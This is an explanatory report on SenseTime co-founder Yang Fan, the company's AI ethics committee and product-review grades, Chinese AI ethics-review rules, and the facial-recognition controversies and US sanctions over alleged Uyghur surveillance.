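# Yang Fan of SenseTime on AI ethics committees and corporate AI governance

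## Who Yang Fan is and what he has said about AI governance

Yang Fan (杨帆) is a co-founder and executive director of SenseTime, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, and president of SenseCore, the business group that runs its computing infrastructure. He also holds advisory posts at two Chinese ministries. SenseTime set up an internal AI ethics committee in January 2020 and has since published handbooks, reports and white papers on how companies should govern the AI they sell. Yang's public remarks are mostly about chips and computing power, and his colleagues do most of the company's public speaking on ethics.

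SenseTime became known for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, and especially for facial recognition. It listed in Hong Kong at the end of 2021. In the programme for its 2022 forum, SenseTime (2022) described a business covering city management, services to companies, cars and personal life. Generative AI, which produces text, images and video, has since become its main source of revenue. It brought in 77% of revenue in the first half of 2025, according to the company headlines in DoNews' *商汤*, a page on a Chinese technology news site. Revenue for all of 2025 was 5.015 billion yuan, up 32.9%. The company still made an adjusted loss, but it was less than half the previous year's.

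### Career and offices

Yang took his bachelor's and master's degrees in electronic engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing and is now a candidate there for an engineering doctorate, according to the directors' biographies on SenseTime's *Corporate Governance* page. SenseTime credits him with a "pivotal role" in turning several of its core businesses into commercial successes. The first it lists is identity verification, software that confirms that people are who they claim to be, typically by matching a live face to the photo on an identity document. Yang therefore worked at least partly on face recognition before he moved into computing infrastructure. He also led the planning and construction of the company's AI computing centres, and he co-founded and chairs the Artificial Intelligence Computing Power Industry Ecological Alliance (ICPA), an industry alliance around AI chips. SenseTime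 gives no dates for any of these moves, so it is unclear how long Yang was responsible for identity verification and which products were released in that time.

Yang's board seat matters more for governance than his job titles do. He is one of five executives on SenseTime's nine-member board, so he formally shares responsibility for whatever it approves. The board's specialist on AI governance is Xue Lan, a former dean of Tsinghua's public policy school who became chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance in 2019 and joined SenseTime as an independent director in December 2021.

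Outside the company, Yang belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's AI Expert Library, a roster of specialists whom officials can call on. He is also in a Ministry of Science and Technology expert group on "AI social experimentation", the Chinese policy term for field studies of how AI affects people and places. Of the roles in his biography, this is the closest to a governance job. He is a managing director of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence as well. SenseTime does not report what he has advised in any of these posts, and holding them is weak evidence of influence.

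### What an ethics committee is, and who speaks on ethics at SenseTime

A corporate AI ethics committee is a standing group that writes a company's ethical principles for AI and checks its products against them. Senior managers usually fill most of the seats, sometimes with a few outsiders. Unlike a regulator, which can fine a company or take a product off the market, the committee has only the authority that management gives it and can take back. So it matters which executives publicly support the committee, and whether they include the people who run the company's big businesses.

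SenseTime's *AI Ethics and Governance* page describes the company's AI Ethics and Governance Committee as the "primary responsible body" for ethics, with core duties that include reviews across the product lines. Its internal members are senior leaders from related departments. The board of directors or two internal members can nominate external members, so Yang, as a director, has at least a formal role in choosing them.

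Three other people make most of SenseTime's public statements on AI governance. Xu Li, the chief executive and chairman, speaks for the company on matters of principle. In a signed article, *AI ethics*, Xu argued that AI will probably never be free of bias, because algorithms learn from data that human prejudice and historical inequity have already skewed. Xu wrote that trying to remove all bias is unrealistic and can turn into a game of cat and mouse, and that the company should instead aim to make AI safer, fairer and more sustainable. Xu compared the controls AI needs to the brakes and lights on a bicycle, which give a rider the confidence to get on. The article ends with a commitment to support "any universal framework of ethical AI governance", which is vague enough to be consistent with almost any law.

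Zhang Wang, a vice president, chairs the committee. In the foreword to the committee's handbook, SenseTime's *商汤科技AI伦理与治理宣传手册* (2025), Zhang wrote that ethics governance is an organic part of strategy and daily operations and more than an added constraint.

The third is Tian Feng, who has led SenseTime's in-house research institute and handles the theory. He presented the company's white paper on AI governance when SenseTime launched it at a Shanghai conference in September 2022. According to the accompanying release (SenseTime, 2022), the paper describes governance as having moved from debates over principles to debates over policy, and then to the current stage, in which companies must prove their claims by technical testing.

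### Yang at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference

That conference was the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held every year in Shanghai. SenseTime holds its own forum there, and the programmes are a fair guide to which people the company wants to speak on each topic.

In 2021 Yang was not among the listed speakers. The programme for 9 July, published by SenseTime (2021), included a ten-minute ceremony to launch ICPA, the alliance he co-founded. It lists no names for the ceremony, so he may well have been on stage. The next item was a dialogue on the opportunities and challenges of AI between Xu Li and Xue Lan, who joined SenseTime's board five months later. In its release that day, SenseTime (2021) reported that Xue called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Xu instead emphasised a "development-oriented" ethics that balances several aims and judges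 AI by whether it helps society advance.

SenseTime's ethics page still features an item from that year's conference titled "AI Governance in a New Era: SenseTime's Answer Is Development". The company does not name the speaker, and nothing connects the item to Yang. An older page, SenseTime's *Ethical and Responsible AI*, includes a WAIC highlight dated 10 July 2021, also without a named speaker, which may or may not be the same item. Xu Li is the most likely speaker, since he had made the development argument on stage the day before, but this is an inference from the wording and the date.

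The division of labour was clearest at the 2022 conference, where two of Yang's colleagues spoke about governance while Yang, the co-founder who sits on ministry panels, moderated a discussion about hardware. Tian Feng presented the governance white paper, and Gong Chao, who headed research on technology policy and ethics at Tian's institute, joined a panel on "technology governance systems". Yang's session, a 35-minute ICPA round table on building an "intelligent computing ecosystem", was the last in the company's own forum. His guests were the director of the Shanghai Supercomputer Center, a professor of microelectronics and executives from two Chinese chip designers, Biren Technology and Enflame.

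SenseTime's *Forum Introduction* (2025) lists Zhang Wang, as ethics committee chair, at a signing ceremony with Stella Christie, Indonesia's vice minister for higher education, science and technology. Yang is listed an hour later on the same programme, with Xu Li, at a three-minute signing with Huawei's Ascend chip business.

Two days after that forum, on 29 July 2025, Yang represented SenseTime at another signing, this time with the government of Chenghai, a district of the city of Shantou with more than 60,000 toy makers and traders. According to SenseTime's *Industry-Specific Large Model Benchmarks Accelerate AI Integration into Key Sectors* (2025), the two sides would build China's first industrial base for "AI + Toys", with three centres and ten "innovation platforms". The platforms cover areas such as materials, financing, talent and marketing, but none is about children's safety or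 children's data. SenseTime has shown awareness of the subject before, as its older ethics page highlights a June 2021 seminar on protecting minors online. The committee may have reviewed the toy plans separately, and a press release about a regional deal would not normally report such a review. Still, of all Yang's engagements at or around WAIC, this one offered the most obvious opportunity to discuss ethics, and the company's account of it does not mention the subject.

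On 18 July 2026, Yang gave a keynote at SenseTime's forum. According to NetEase's *商汤大装置联合近20家生态伙伴发起“银河计划”，将共建5个万卡级国产智算集群* (2026), he argued that it was time for large-scale commercial use of Chinese AI infrastructure, because demand was soaring and Chinese chips were maturing fast. He said that replacing foreign technology takes more than swapping one chip for another and requires coordination along the whole chain from components to applications. Sina's *WAIC｜商汤大装置杨帆：未来5年，AI 基础设施生态系统将重构* (2026) reported that at a forum hosted by SenseCore the next day, he predicted that the entire hardware ecosystem upstream of AI would be rebuilt over the next five years, giving the industry new room to grow. Securities Times' *商汤大装置杨帆：国产AI基础设施规模化商用的窗口期已全面到来* quoted him predicting that the use of AI models would keep growing faster than many people expect, but did not report him saying what should happen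 if safeguards grow more slowly.

### Yang on ethics, self-regulation and law

The sources read for this report contain no statement by Yang about the ethics committee and no general argument from him about AI ethics, self-regulation or law. They cover WAIC in 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026, but cover his interviews and Tsinghua's governance forums only briefly, so he may have spoken on the subject elsewhere.

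The innocent explanation is that large companies give each topic to a designated speaker, and a head of computing who improvised on ethics would be intruding on the chair's topic. It's also possible that Yang doesn't regard ethics as part of the infrastructure business. The record doesn't show which is right, but the innocent explanation fits badly with SenseTime's doctrine. Zhang's foreword calls for respect for the public interest as a premise everywhere, from top-level decisions and product design to data management and dealings with partners. Yang makes top-level decisions and deals with partners, so if ethics really applies throughout the company, it would be natural for him to discuss it now and then.

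Yang's own remarks consistently focus on technical and commercial needs. At a technology summit in May 2022, he named computing power, algorithms and data as the three elements AI requires, according to SenseCore's *Yang Fan, Co-founder of SenseTime* (2022). Zhang started from nearly the same list in the foreword, but wrote that the value of technology depends on more than algorithms and computing power, and above all on whether a company can steer it with sound governance and clear values. When SenseTime upgraded SenseCore in 2025, Yang promised to help customers with technical, product and commercialisation problems, in remarks quoted by ijiwei (2025). He did not list ethical or legal problems, which customers who use large models (very large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) in hospitals or banks presumably also have.

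Zhang and Yang both favour the term *bihuan* (闭环), "closed loop", though it is common jargon in Chinese business and the overlap may mean little. For Zhang, a responsible company must close the loop between ideas, institutions and execution. In the 2026 keynote, Yang wanted Chinese hardware and software to form a closed loop too. According to NetEase, he described it as large in scale, profitable and driven by the market.

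Yang comes closest to a position on governance in his case for domestic technology, which is about who controls the supply of AI. A company that runs on Chinese chips depends less on what foreign governments allow it to buy. Yang has discussed this question of power and law publicly for years, but it does not address whether SenseTime should turn down a customer, or who inside the company could make it do so.

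## How SenseTime's ethics committee reviews products

On paper, the AI Ethics and Governance Committee is the body inside SenseTime that can stop a product. In its September 2022 white paper, SenseTime identified Yang as a committee member and printed a two-sentence statement by him. Yang said that the core requirement is to develop responsible AI, and that in governance and compliance companies should "think one step ahead and act one step ahead". This suggests that he wants companies to act before the law forces them to, but he named no product that SenseTime should refuse to build and no loss that it should accept.

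### Who sits on the committee

In 2022 the committee had six members, of whom four were SenseTime executives and two were outside experts. According to the practice report SenseTime published late that year, the committee answered to the board of directors and oversaw a secretariat, a working group and a panel of expert advisers. Zhang Wang was the chair, so Yang must have held one of the other three executive seats. SenseTime did not name the remaining two executives or the outside experts.

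Yang is also listed on the steering committee or editorial board of five SenseTime ethics publications from 2020 to 2023, including the 2022 practice report. These listings don't show that he wrote any of them. SenseTime credits the writing to others, including Tian Feng, and several other vice presidents are on the same lists. According to SenseTime's December 2025 handbook, Yang became an adviser in July 2021 to the governance working group of the expert committee for Shanghai's national AI pilot zone. This outside appointment is stronger evidence of his involvement in governance than the publication lists, and unlike his ministry posts, it has governance in its name.

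The handbook describes three tiers. The chair and members decide strategy and major questions, the secretariat runs daily business, and specialist groups carry out projects. SenseTime also lists rules that its 2022 reports did not mention, such as a system for outside members, a security policy for large models and a code of conduct for suppliers. The company no longer gives the number of members or names anyone except the chair, so it is unclear whether Yang still has a seat. If he does, he helps oversee the review of products from SenseCore, where he is president. The committee's charter may require him to step aside in such cases, but the handbook gives only the charter's title and a one-line description.

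### How the principles changed

The committee checks products against principles that SenseTime has rewritten once and reinterpreted several times. The four principles in the 2020 code were respect for law and local culture, public benefit, responsible handling of data, and open and trustworthy research. In it, SenseTime wrote that people should have the right to know when a company collects their biometric data, and to have those data corrected or deleted. It also praised OpenAI for releasing only a reduced version of GPT-2, an early language model, to prevent misuse.

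In November 2021 SenseTime replaced the four principles with "balanced development", the idea that a company should pursue AI development and governance together. It includes three principles. "Putting people first" covers human rights, privacy and freedom from bias. "Controllable technology" means that humans develop AI, control it and are responsible for what it does. "Sustainable development" covers society, the economy, culture and the environment. SenseTime said it arrived at this scheme by collecting the world's AI ethics policies, proposals and standards and sorting them into three groups.

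The most contentious claim in the 2021 report appears in a heading under sustainable development, which calls the right to development the greatest social responsibility and human right. (The heading at the start of the chapter itself omits "and human right".) SenseTime supports the claim with China's record in reducing poverty and with the UN's Declaration on the Right to Development, which it misdates to 2019; the General Assembly adopted it in 1986. The declaration does call development an inalienable right, but it also treats human rights as indivisible, so it is poor support for ranking one of them first. A committee that accepted this ranking would start a product review with a bias towards release whenever a useful product threatened someone's privacy. SenseTime doesn't draw that conclusion, and its list of indicators doesn't rank development above privacy, but SenseTime doesn't explain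 which should take priority when they conflict.

In the 2021 report, SenseTime also wrote that its ethics principle of "controllable technology" refers to compliance in how people use AI, but even more to China's independent control of core technology. As examples it listed the founding of Yang's chip alliance (ICPA) and work to adapt its software to chips from the Chinese designers Cambricon and Hygon. These are reasonable aims for a company that fears losing its suppliers, but they do nothing for a person whom a camera has misidentified. By September 2022, SenseTime's definition of the principle covered only human control and human responsibility.

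The same white paper compared development and governance to a car's engine and steering wheel, and set the goal of "responsible and assessable" AI, meaning that a company should keep records that let others check its claims. In its July 2023 report, SenseTime kept the three principles and called for a "dynamic balance". An open letter that March had warned that AI laboratories were in an out-of-control race, and SenseTime borrowed the phrase to say that governance should avoid such a race too. SenseTime's wording has changed considerably, but its worry that regulation might come too early or go too far has remained. In the 2025 handbook, SenseTime traces the three ideas back to 2017, which is hard to reconcile with the four different principles of 2020.

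### From self-assessment to release

SenseTime built the review in stages. In 2019 it began building a library of good and bad cases in AI ethics from around the world. It added the indicators and a company-wide review in 2021, and the risk grades in 2022. The 2025 handbook describes the process most fully.

When a product team proposes a product, it opens a ticket on an internal platform and fills in a self-assessment of the design. Ethics reviewers then grade the product and send back a second checklist for the development stage. The grade depends on how the product could affect the safety of the final product, individual rights, fair markets, public safety and the environment.

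| Grade | Which products | Follow-up after release |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no risk | No machine learning or other AI functions | None listed |
| E1, low risk | No obvious effect on the five areas | None listed |
| E2, medium risk | An indirect effect, or a potentially important one | Some products, chosen at random or because they need attention |
| E3, high risk | A direct bearing on the five areas | All products |
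| E4, prohibited | Contrary to SenseTime's principles or to the law | The team must change or abandon the design |

Before release, the team reopens the ticket and supplies the information required by the second checklist. The reviewers either clear the product or send it back for changes. They may review it again once it is in operation, and ask the team for documents or for help questioning customers and users. In 2022 SenseTime wrote that all its AI products had to pass a review at the proposal, release and operation stages. The 2025 procedure includes no follow-up for low-risk products, which may mean that SenseTime has narrowed its reviews or just that it now describes them more candidly. Without follow-up, a mistake in the first grading could go unnoticed for a long time.

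The checklists are based on a three-level hierarchy of indicators. The three principles form the first level. The second has 11 headings: freedom from bias, privacy, beneficial purpose, human rights, transparency, reliability, verifiability, data governance, accountability, legal compliance and sustainable development. The third has 36 specific items, which SenseTime listed in full in its 2021 report. They include explicit consent, minimal processing of data, the needs of special groups, reproducible results and a mechanism for stopping the system.

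The list is sensible and more concrete than most statements of AI principles, but the reports don't explain how reviewers use it. SenseTime gives no weights or pass marks, and it doesn't explain how 36 answers about a product's qualities lead to one grade for its possible harm. Two reviewers could agree on every item and still disagree about whether an effect on individual rights is "direct" (E3) or "indirect" (E2), a distinction that determines whether a follow-up is certain.

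Alongside the ethics review, a data security committee assesses how a product handles personal information, and a working group sorts algorithms by factors such as the number of users and how much they influence behaviour. SenseTime also attacks its own models to find weaknesses, for example with images altered to cause errors.

### The chess robot

The 2022 white paper has a chapter on ethical product design with one case, the SenseRobot. SenseTime launched it in August 2022 as its first AI product for households. The robot sits on a desk and uses a camera and a mechanical arm to play Chinese chess against a child on a real board. SenseTime presented it as a way to get children away from screens, and wrote that it improves their concentration and protects their eyesight. It has 26 difficulty levels and more than 100 endgame puzzles.

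SenseTime doesn't give the robot's grade, the reviewers' findings or any changes they asked for, but its rules allow a partial reconstruction of the review. The robot uses machine learning, so it can't be E0. It puts a camera and a moving arm in front of children at home, which affects both product safety and individual rights, so E2 or E3 seems more likely than E1. At the proposal stage, the reviewers should have asked who consents for a child, what the camera records and how the arm stops. Before release, they should have asked for evidence on each point. After release, a follow-up would have been certain at E3 but only possible at E2.

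SenseTime may have done all of this, and done it well, but the chapter reads like a product brochure and ends by crediting the robot with putting people first. The robot is also an easy case for a company whose business then included city management. A product the committee had sent back twice would have been much better evidence that the system works.

### Who can stop a product

In both its 2021 report and its 2022 white paper, SenseTime wrote that through the review it can reject a proposal, halt a project in development or withdraw a product already on sale. Both documents attribute these powers to "we", the company. None of the reports explains whether the board or the chief executive can overrule the committee, or how often the full committee votes on a product. In 2022 a separate "ethics risk review group" handled the grading scheme. The topics listed for the outside members' independent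 opinions were strategy, the committee's plans and the choice of advisers.

The best evidence that the review has had some force comes from 2021, when SenseTime reported that it had reviewed every proposal for a new product since the review began and had refused 10% of them on ethical grounds. That rate would be high for finished plans with customers waiting, but very low for rough ideas that the teams could revise and resubmit. SenseTime didn't give the number of proposals, describe any that it refused or mention a product that it had withdrawn from sale. Its two reports of 2022, the 2023 report and the 2025 handbook contain no newer figure, though its annual reports on environmental and social matters might. According to the handbook, SenseTime plans to publish reports on its ethics reviews in 2026–2027, and the most useful addition to them would be a list of refusals with reasons.

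The system also has a gap, because SenseTime grades products and none of the 36 indicators covers who buys them. The same software could be fairly harmless in an office lobby but dangerous if an abusive police force used it. The self-assessment form may cover this, but SenseTime has not printed it in these reports.

SenseTime's written standard for the committee's independence is good. Outsiders must hold at least a third of the seats, and they may not have any other post at SenseTime or any relationship that could impair their judgement. The 2022 committee had two outsiders among its six members, exactly the minimum. But nobody can check the other two requirements without the outsiders' names.

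SenseTime's known academic partners have close ties to the company. Xue Lan served with Yang on the steering committee of the 2022 practice report, and was by then an independent director of SenseTime. He also heads a Tsinghua institute for AI governance, and SenseTime is a vice-chair of the institute's development committee. Ji Weidong, a law professor on the same steering committee, directs a research centre that his university founded jointly with SenseTime. The best-known scholars around SenseTime's ethics work are therefore not outsiders under the company's own rule, and Xue's directorship would seem to bar him from one of the outside seats. These ties don't show that either man has been lenient with the company, and an independent director is supposed to challenge management.

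### Is it ethics washing?

A company is "ethics washing" if it publicises its ethics work to look responsible and keep regulators away, while still selling what it would have sold anyway. Sceptics can find some support for this charge against SenseTime in the handbook, which has many pages of photographs of meetings and awards but none about a refused product.

In 2022 SenseTime cited IBM research in which more than half of the organisations surveyed had endorsed common principles of AI ethics, but fewer than a quarter had put them into practice. SenseTime explained the gap by saying that business units may neglect ethics work when they see no short-term return. The company argues on its ethics page that there is a return, because ethics governance helps companies to spot risks earlier, design better products and win more trust in the market.

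Ethics review probably does help the business in many cases. A team that discovers a privacy flaw at the proposal stage saves money, and a bank will pay more for software it trusts. But this argument only covers cases where the ethical choice is also profitable, and those don't require a committee with a veto. A harder case is a legal, profitable product that harms people who aren't customers, and SenseTime has published no example of the committee rejecting one. The workflow is too detailed to be just for show, and the 10% figure counts in its favour, but an outsider can't tell whether the committee has ever made SenseTime lose a sale it badly wanted.

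### What Chinese law now requires

SenseTime could design its committee more or less as it liked until China's Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (2023) took effect on 1 December that year. The Measures require companies working in AI to have an ethics committee if their research touches ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including both men and women, experts in technology, ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation. Members must step aside when they have a conflict of interest. Decisions need the support of two-thirds of the members present, and the committee can suspend or end work it has already approved.

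SenseTime's six-member committee of 2022 would have been one person short of the seven the measures require. The company's rule on outsiders is stricter than the measures, which set no minimum share. It requires a third of the seats to go to outsiders, which means at least three people on a committee of seven. In January 2025, SenseTime passed an official certification of its committee's management system, as one of the first AI companies in a government pilot, so it has presumably added members since 2022.

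In 2026, the industry ministry and nine other departments jointly issued rules specifically for AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The final text, the trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Service (2026), is dated 20 March and took effect on issue, though the ministry announced it only on 3 April. It keeps the 2023 membership rules and adds that the committee must include experts in AI technology and its applications. Committees normally have 30 days to approve a project, reject it or ask for changes, and applicants can appeal. The company must provide the committee with staff, premises and money, and take "effective measures" to keep it independent. This is a weak guarantee of independence because the company under review still pays for the committee.

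The stronger safeguard is outside re-examination, which SenseTime's published procedure lacks. For the riskiest work, the committee's approval is only a first step. A provincial authority or a ministry then convenes at least five experts, none of them from the committee that gave the approval, to check whether its opinion was lawful and reasonable. The committee must base its final decision on theirs. According to China Electronics News, this applies to three kinds of AI development:

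- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk

The list does not name facial recognition, so a face-matching product would go to outside experts only if it fell under one of these headings. Generative AI could easily fall under the second, but the 2026 measures exempt a project from re-examination if it already needs registration, filing or a licence under the rules for generative AI, synthetic media or recommendation algorithms, and those rules make ethics a condition. Much of SenseTime's current business may qualify. The exemption avoids duplicate work, but it also replaces a panel of independent experts with a regulator that may mainly be checking something else, such as political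 content.

The state's rules also do little for public scrutiny. Companies must register their committee's members and charter on a national platform and file a report every year, so officials should know who the outside members of SenseTime's committee are, but the measures don't require the company to tell anyone else. The ministry began trying out the review system in selected provinces in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), and it is still unclear how strictly officials will apply the rules.

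## Facial recognition, privacy and the US sanctions

In December 2021, the US Treasury accused SenseTime of developing software to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region in north-western China. This is the most serious accusation against the company, which denies it. The Commerce Department had restricted exports to SenseTime two years earlier. Yang built up the company's identity verification business, which uses facial recognition, a subject that Selwyn, Andrejevic and colleagues call "much talked about, but poorly understood" in *Facial Recognition Technology*. The term covers several quite different activities, so his work on identity verification doesn't by itself connect him to the accusation.

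### Checking, searching and classifying

The least intrusive use of facial recognition is to check that a person is who they claim to be, as a bank does when it compares a new customer's selfie with an identity card. The software makes a single comparison, and the customer normally knows about it.

When police search for a face, they compare a camera image of a stranger with every face in a database. Most people in the database have done nothing wrong and don't know about the search. Software can also classify faces by a trait such as age, sex or ethnicity, which requires neither a database nor anyone's name.

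Searching is riskier than checking because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. A search of ten million faces will then yield about ten false matches. The police get those names plus the right one if the wanted person is in the database, and only wrong names if not.

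If ten million customers log in to a bank with the same software and 1% of them are impostors, the bank should expect about 0.1 false matches, because only an impostor can cause one. That is a hundredth of the number the police got from a single search.

Live cameras make the problem much worse. If the police compare 100,000 passers-by a day with a watch list of 10,000 people, the software makes a billion comparisons and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The police can require a closer match, but then they will miss more of the people they want. SenseTime has offered equipment for this kind of work. Its SenseAtlas product could recognise faces in real time on up to 224 video streams per server, according to Yicai Global's *SenseTime Collaborates With Huawei to Introduce Ultra High-Precision Facial Recognition Solution*.

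Better accuracy would reduce these errors, but it wouldn't make classification by ethnicity safer. If a police force is persecuting a minority, software that identifies members of that minority more accurately does more harm.

### Yang and the Chongqing police

Identity verification is checking, the mildest of the three. SenseTime's product page *SenseFoundry Enterprise ID* advertises face authentication and "liveness detection", which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera rather than a photo or a mask. The company claims more than 40 billion algorithm calls a year. Going by his official biography, Yang worked on the part of facial recognition that raises the fewest objections.

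But Yang also promoted the use of facial recognition to search for people. In 2016, as head of product development, he claimed that police in Chongqing, a city in south-western China, had used SenseTime's technology to identify 69 suspects and catch 14 fugitives within 40 days. "What we've accomplished happens only in movies," he said, according to *SenseTime and Public Safety* (2018), a Harvard Business School student essay that takes the remark from Forbes.

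Catching fugitives is a benefit, and in 2016 SenseTime had no ethics committee whose rules Yang could have cited. But he mentioned only the successes, and nobody can tell whether the system worked well without knowing how many people the police wrongly suspected. The remark also shows that his involvement went beyond bank customers and their selfies. He doesn't seem to have commented publicly on privacy or the US sanctions, and nothing published connects him personally with Xinjiang.

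### The export restrictions of 2019

On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, and eight were companies, including SenseTime, its competitors Megvii and Yitu, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) implicates all 28 in human rights abuses during China's "campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It describes the police bodies as "engaging" in the conduct and the companies as "enabling" it.

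The rule contains no evidence specific to SenseTime. To list a company, a committee of officials from several departments needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has acted against US interests or may do so, which is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. A majority of the committee can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a company listed by mistake may find it hard to get off.

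The listing bars anyone from sending SenseTime items covered by US export rules without a licence, which officials refuse by default for most items. It mainly affects SenseTime's supply of chips and other technology. It doesn't stop the company from selling its own products or Americans from buying its shares.

The listing was still in force in June 2026, according to SpyLedger, an unofficial tracker of surveillance companies. The entry now names a subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime Technology Development, with "Sense Time" as an alias, according to the trade-compliance database FEOC Platform.

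### The investment ban of 2021

On 10 December 2021 the US Treasury put SenseTime Group on a list of companies that it links to China's military or surveillance industry. The legal ground was that SenseTime owned a company active in surveillance technology. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse* adds that this subsidiary, Shenzhen SenseTime, had developed programs that can determine a person's ethnicity, "with a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs". According to the Treasury, the subsidiary had highlighted in patent applications its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks.

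The measure bars Americans from buying or selling SenseTime's publicly traded securities, including funds and derivatives designed to give exposure to them. It doesn't freeze the company's assets or forbid ordinary trade with it. SpyLedger still listed the ban in June 2026.

The US Treasury imposed its ban when SenseTime was about to sell shares to the public in Hong Kong. The South China Morning Post's *US sanctions Chinese AI firm SenseTime, Xinjiang officials, citing human rights abuses* reported that the US$768 million offering appeared to face a delay. The ban kept Americans from buying the shares, but SenseTime still listed before the end of the year, so the ban delayed the sale by less than three weeks.

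### The Pentagon's list

A third measure, whose stated grounds do not concern Uyghurs, came in January 2025, when the Pentagon included SenseTime in its list of "Chinese military companies". SenseTime replied that the decision had "no factual basis", as CBS News reported. The Pentagon kept the company on the list in June 2026. The grounds in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) are an indirect affiliation with the state body that supervises government-owned companies and an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

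Yang sits on an expert roster at that ministry, but the Pentagon doesn't mention him or explain what the affiliation involves. It gives similar grounds for listing Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, so we can learn little about SenseTime's conduct from the listing. The listing mainly affects defence procurement. In *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster advises Pentagon contractors to make sure they don't buy goods or services from listed companies.

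### SenseTime's denials and the evidence

SenseTime was defending its surveillance business before the first sanctions. "We are not a surveillance company," the co-founder Wang Xiaogang told Nikkei in 2018, according to Biometric Update's *SenseTime plans to expand AI applications*. SenseTime did sell surveillance technology, so the claim is fair only if Wang meant that the company also had other customers. Fortune's *In China Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (2018) placed SenseTime and Megvii at the forefront of the Chinese market. After San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in May 2019, Xu Li argued that governments should regulate the technology instead of restricting its use, according to Dai's *Cities should regulate facial recognition instead of banning it*.

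SenseTime replied to the Treasury the next day in its *Company Statement*, calling the accusations "unfounded" and regretting being "caught in the middle of geopolitical tension". It said that it had complied with the law "in all material respects" wherever it does business, and that its "AI Ethics Council" of internal and external experts ensured that it strictly followed ethical standards.

This is a weak answer. SenseTime could have denied ever writing software to recognise Uyghurs, or explained why the patent applications mentioned them, but the statement doesn't mention the software or the applications. The appeal to local law doesn't help much either, because the Treasury was accusing the Chinese authorities themselves of the abuse, so a supplier could obey every instruction from the Xinjiang police and still be complicit.

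A company needs to know the ethnicity of the people in its test photos to check that its software works equally well for everyone, and SenseTime advertises high accuracy "across diverse ethnicities". Such testing could be an innocent reason for software to handle ethnicity, but it doesn't fit well with patent applications that single out one minority.

The patents don't prove that SenseTime supplied such a system to anyone, since companies often patent things they never sell. The Treasury also described a platform in Xinjiang that collects biometric records on millions of Uyghurs and helps police decide whom to investigate, but it didn't claim that SenseTime had built any part of it.

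Other published evidence makes the accusation more plausible but does not settle it. In 2019 the journalist Paul Mozur reported that Chinese authorities were using facial recognition to track Uyghurs, and experts called it the first known case of a government deliberately using AI for racial profiling. SenseTime also had a joint venture with Leon Technology, a security contractor based in Xinjiang, until it sold its stake in 2019. The Treasury put Leon, Megvii and six others on the same investment list six days after adding SenseTime, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2021).

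The Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, goes further in *UHRP Welcomes Latest Magnitsky Sanctions on Perpetrators of Uyghur Genocide*, calling SenseTime one of several companies "implementing blanket surveillance of Uyghurs". Supporting that claim would require evidence of a working system, such as a contract or technical records, which neither the group nor the US government has published. It's reasonable to believe that SenseTime developed the ability to recognise Uyghurs, but much less certain that the police in Xinjiang ever used it.

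### What the ethics committee has answered

SenseTime set up its ethics committee in January 2020, three months after the Commerce Department's listing. The company attributes the decision to China's national ethics policy, though the timing also looks like damage control. There is some support for the company's explanation. In November 2019 the Chinese government had appointed SenseTime to lead a group drafting national standards for facial recognition, according to *Government Asks SenseTime to Lead Plans for National Facial-Recognition Standards* (Ding, 2019). Zhang Wang, who later chaired the committee, spoke for SenseTime about the group's plans, which included privacy. SenseTime therefore had domestic reasons to organise its ethics work as well as the US listing, and both may explain the committee.

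Whether the committee has since dealt with the accusation is more important. SenseTime cited the committee as a defence in 2021, but hasn't published a review of any product for the police or another government customer. The only case in its 2022 white paper is the chess robot. The Treasury gave no dates for the patent applications, so they may be older than the committee, in which case it couldn't have stopped them. But it could still review the old work and announce whether SenseTime offers ethnicity recognition today. Under the company's own rules, reviewers would have good grounds to grade such a product E4, prohibited, because freedom from bias is one of their headings.

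SenseTime has tended to put responsibility on its customers. In remarks quoted in the Harvard essay, its PR manager, Franky Chan, said that "by nature, AI is only a tool" and that whether it serves good or bad causes depends on the user. Chan added that SenseTime doesn't obtain its customers' data, but the essay describes police footage as an important source of training data for the company. SenseTime also acknowledges in its privacy policy that it may process personal data for clients and share data when the authorities require it.

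The same policy makes clients responsible for informing people and obtaining their consent. This can work for a bank, whose customers can read a notice and refuse, but it does not protect someone who walks past a police camera.

### China's own limits

Chinese law has become fairly strict about companies that collect facial data. An early test was a lawsuit by Guo Bing, who bought an annual pass to a wildlife park in Hangzhou in 2019. The park later replaced its fingerprint gates with facial recognition and told visitors that they couldn't enter normally without registering their faces. The trial court awarded Guo 1,038 yuan and ordered the park to delete his facial data, but rejected his other claims.

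Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, welcomed the deletion in an analysis of the case but argued that the courts had read the law in the industry's favour and done little to deter others. Lao also rejects the idea that technology is neutral, since technology shapes society. This is a good reply to Chan, because a program designed to recognise Uyghurs isn't a neutral tool that a customer misused.

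The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, classes facial data as sensitive. A company that relies on consent must obtain it separately for such data, and cameras that identify people in public places must be necessary for public security. The facial recognition measures that took effect on 1 June 2025 add more detail:

- An organisation needs a specific purpose and a real necessity for using facial recognition, and must assess the risks to people beforehand.
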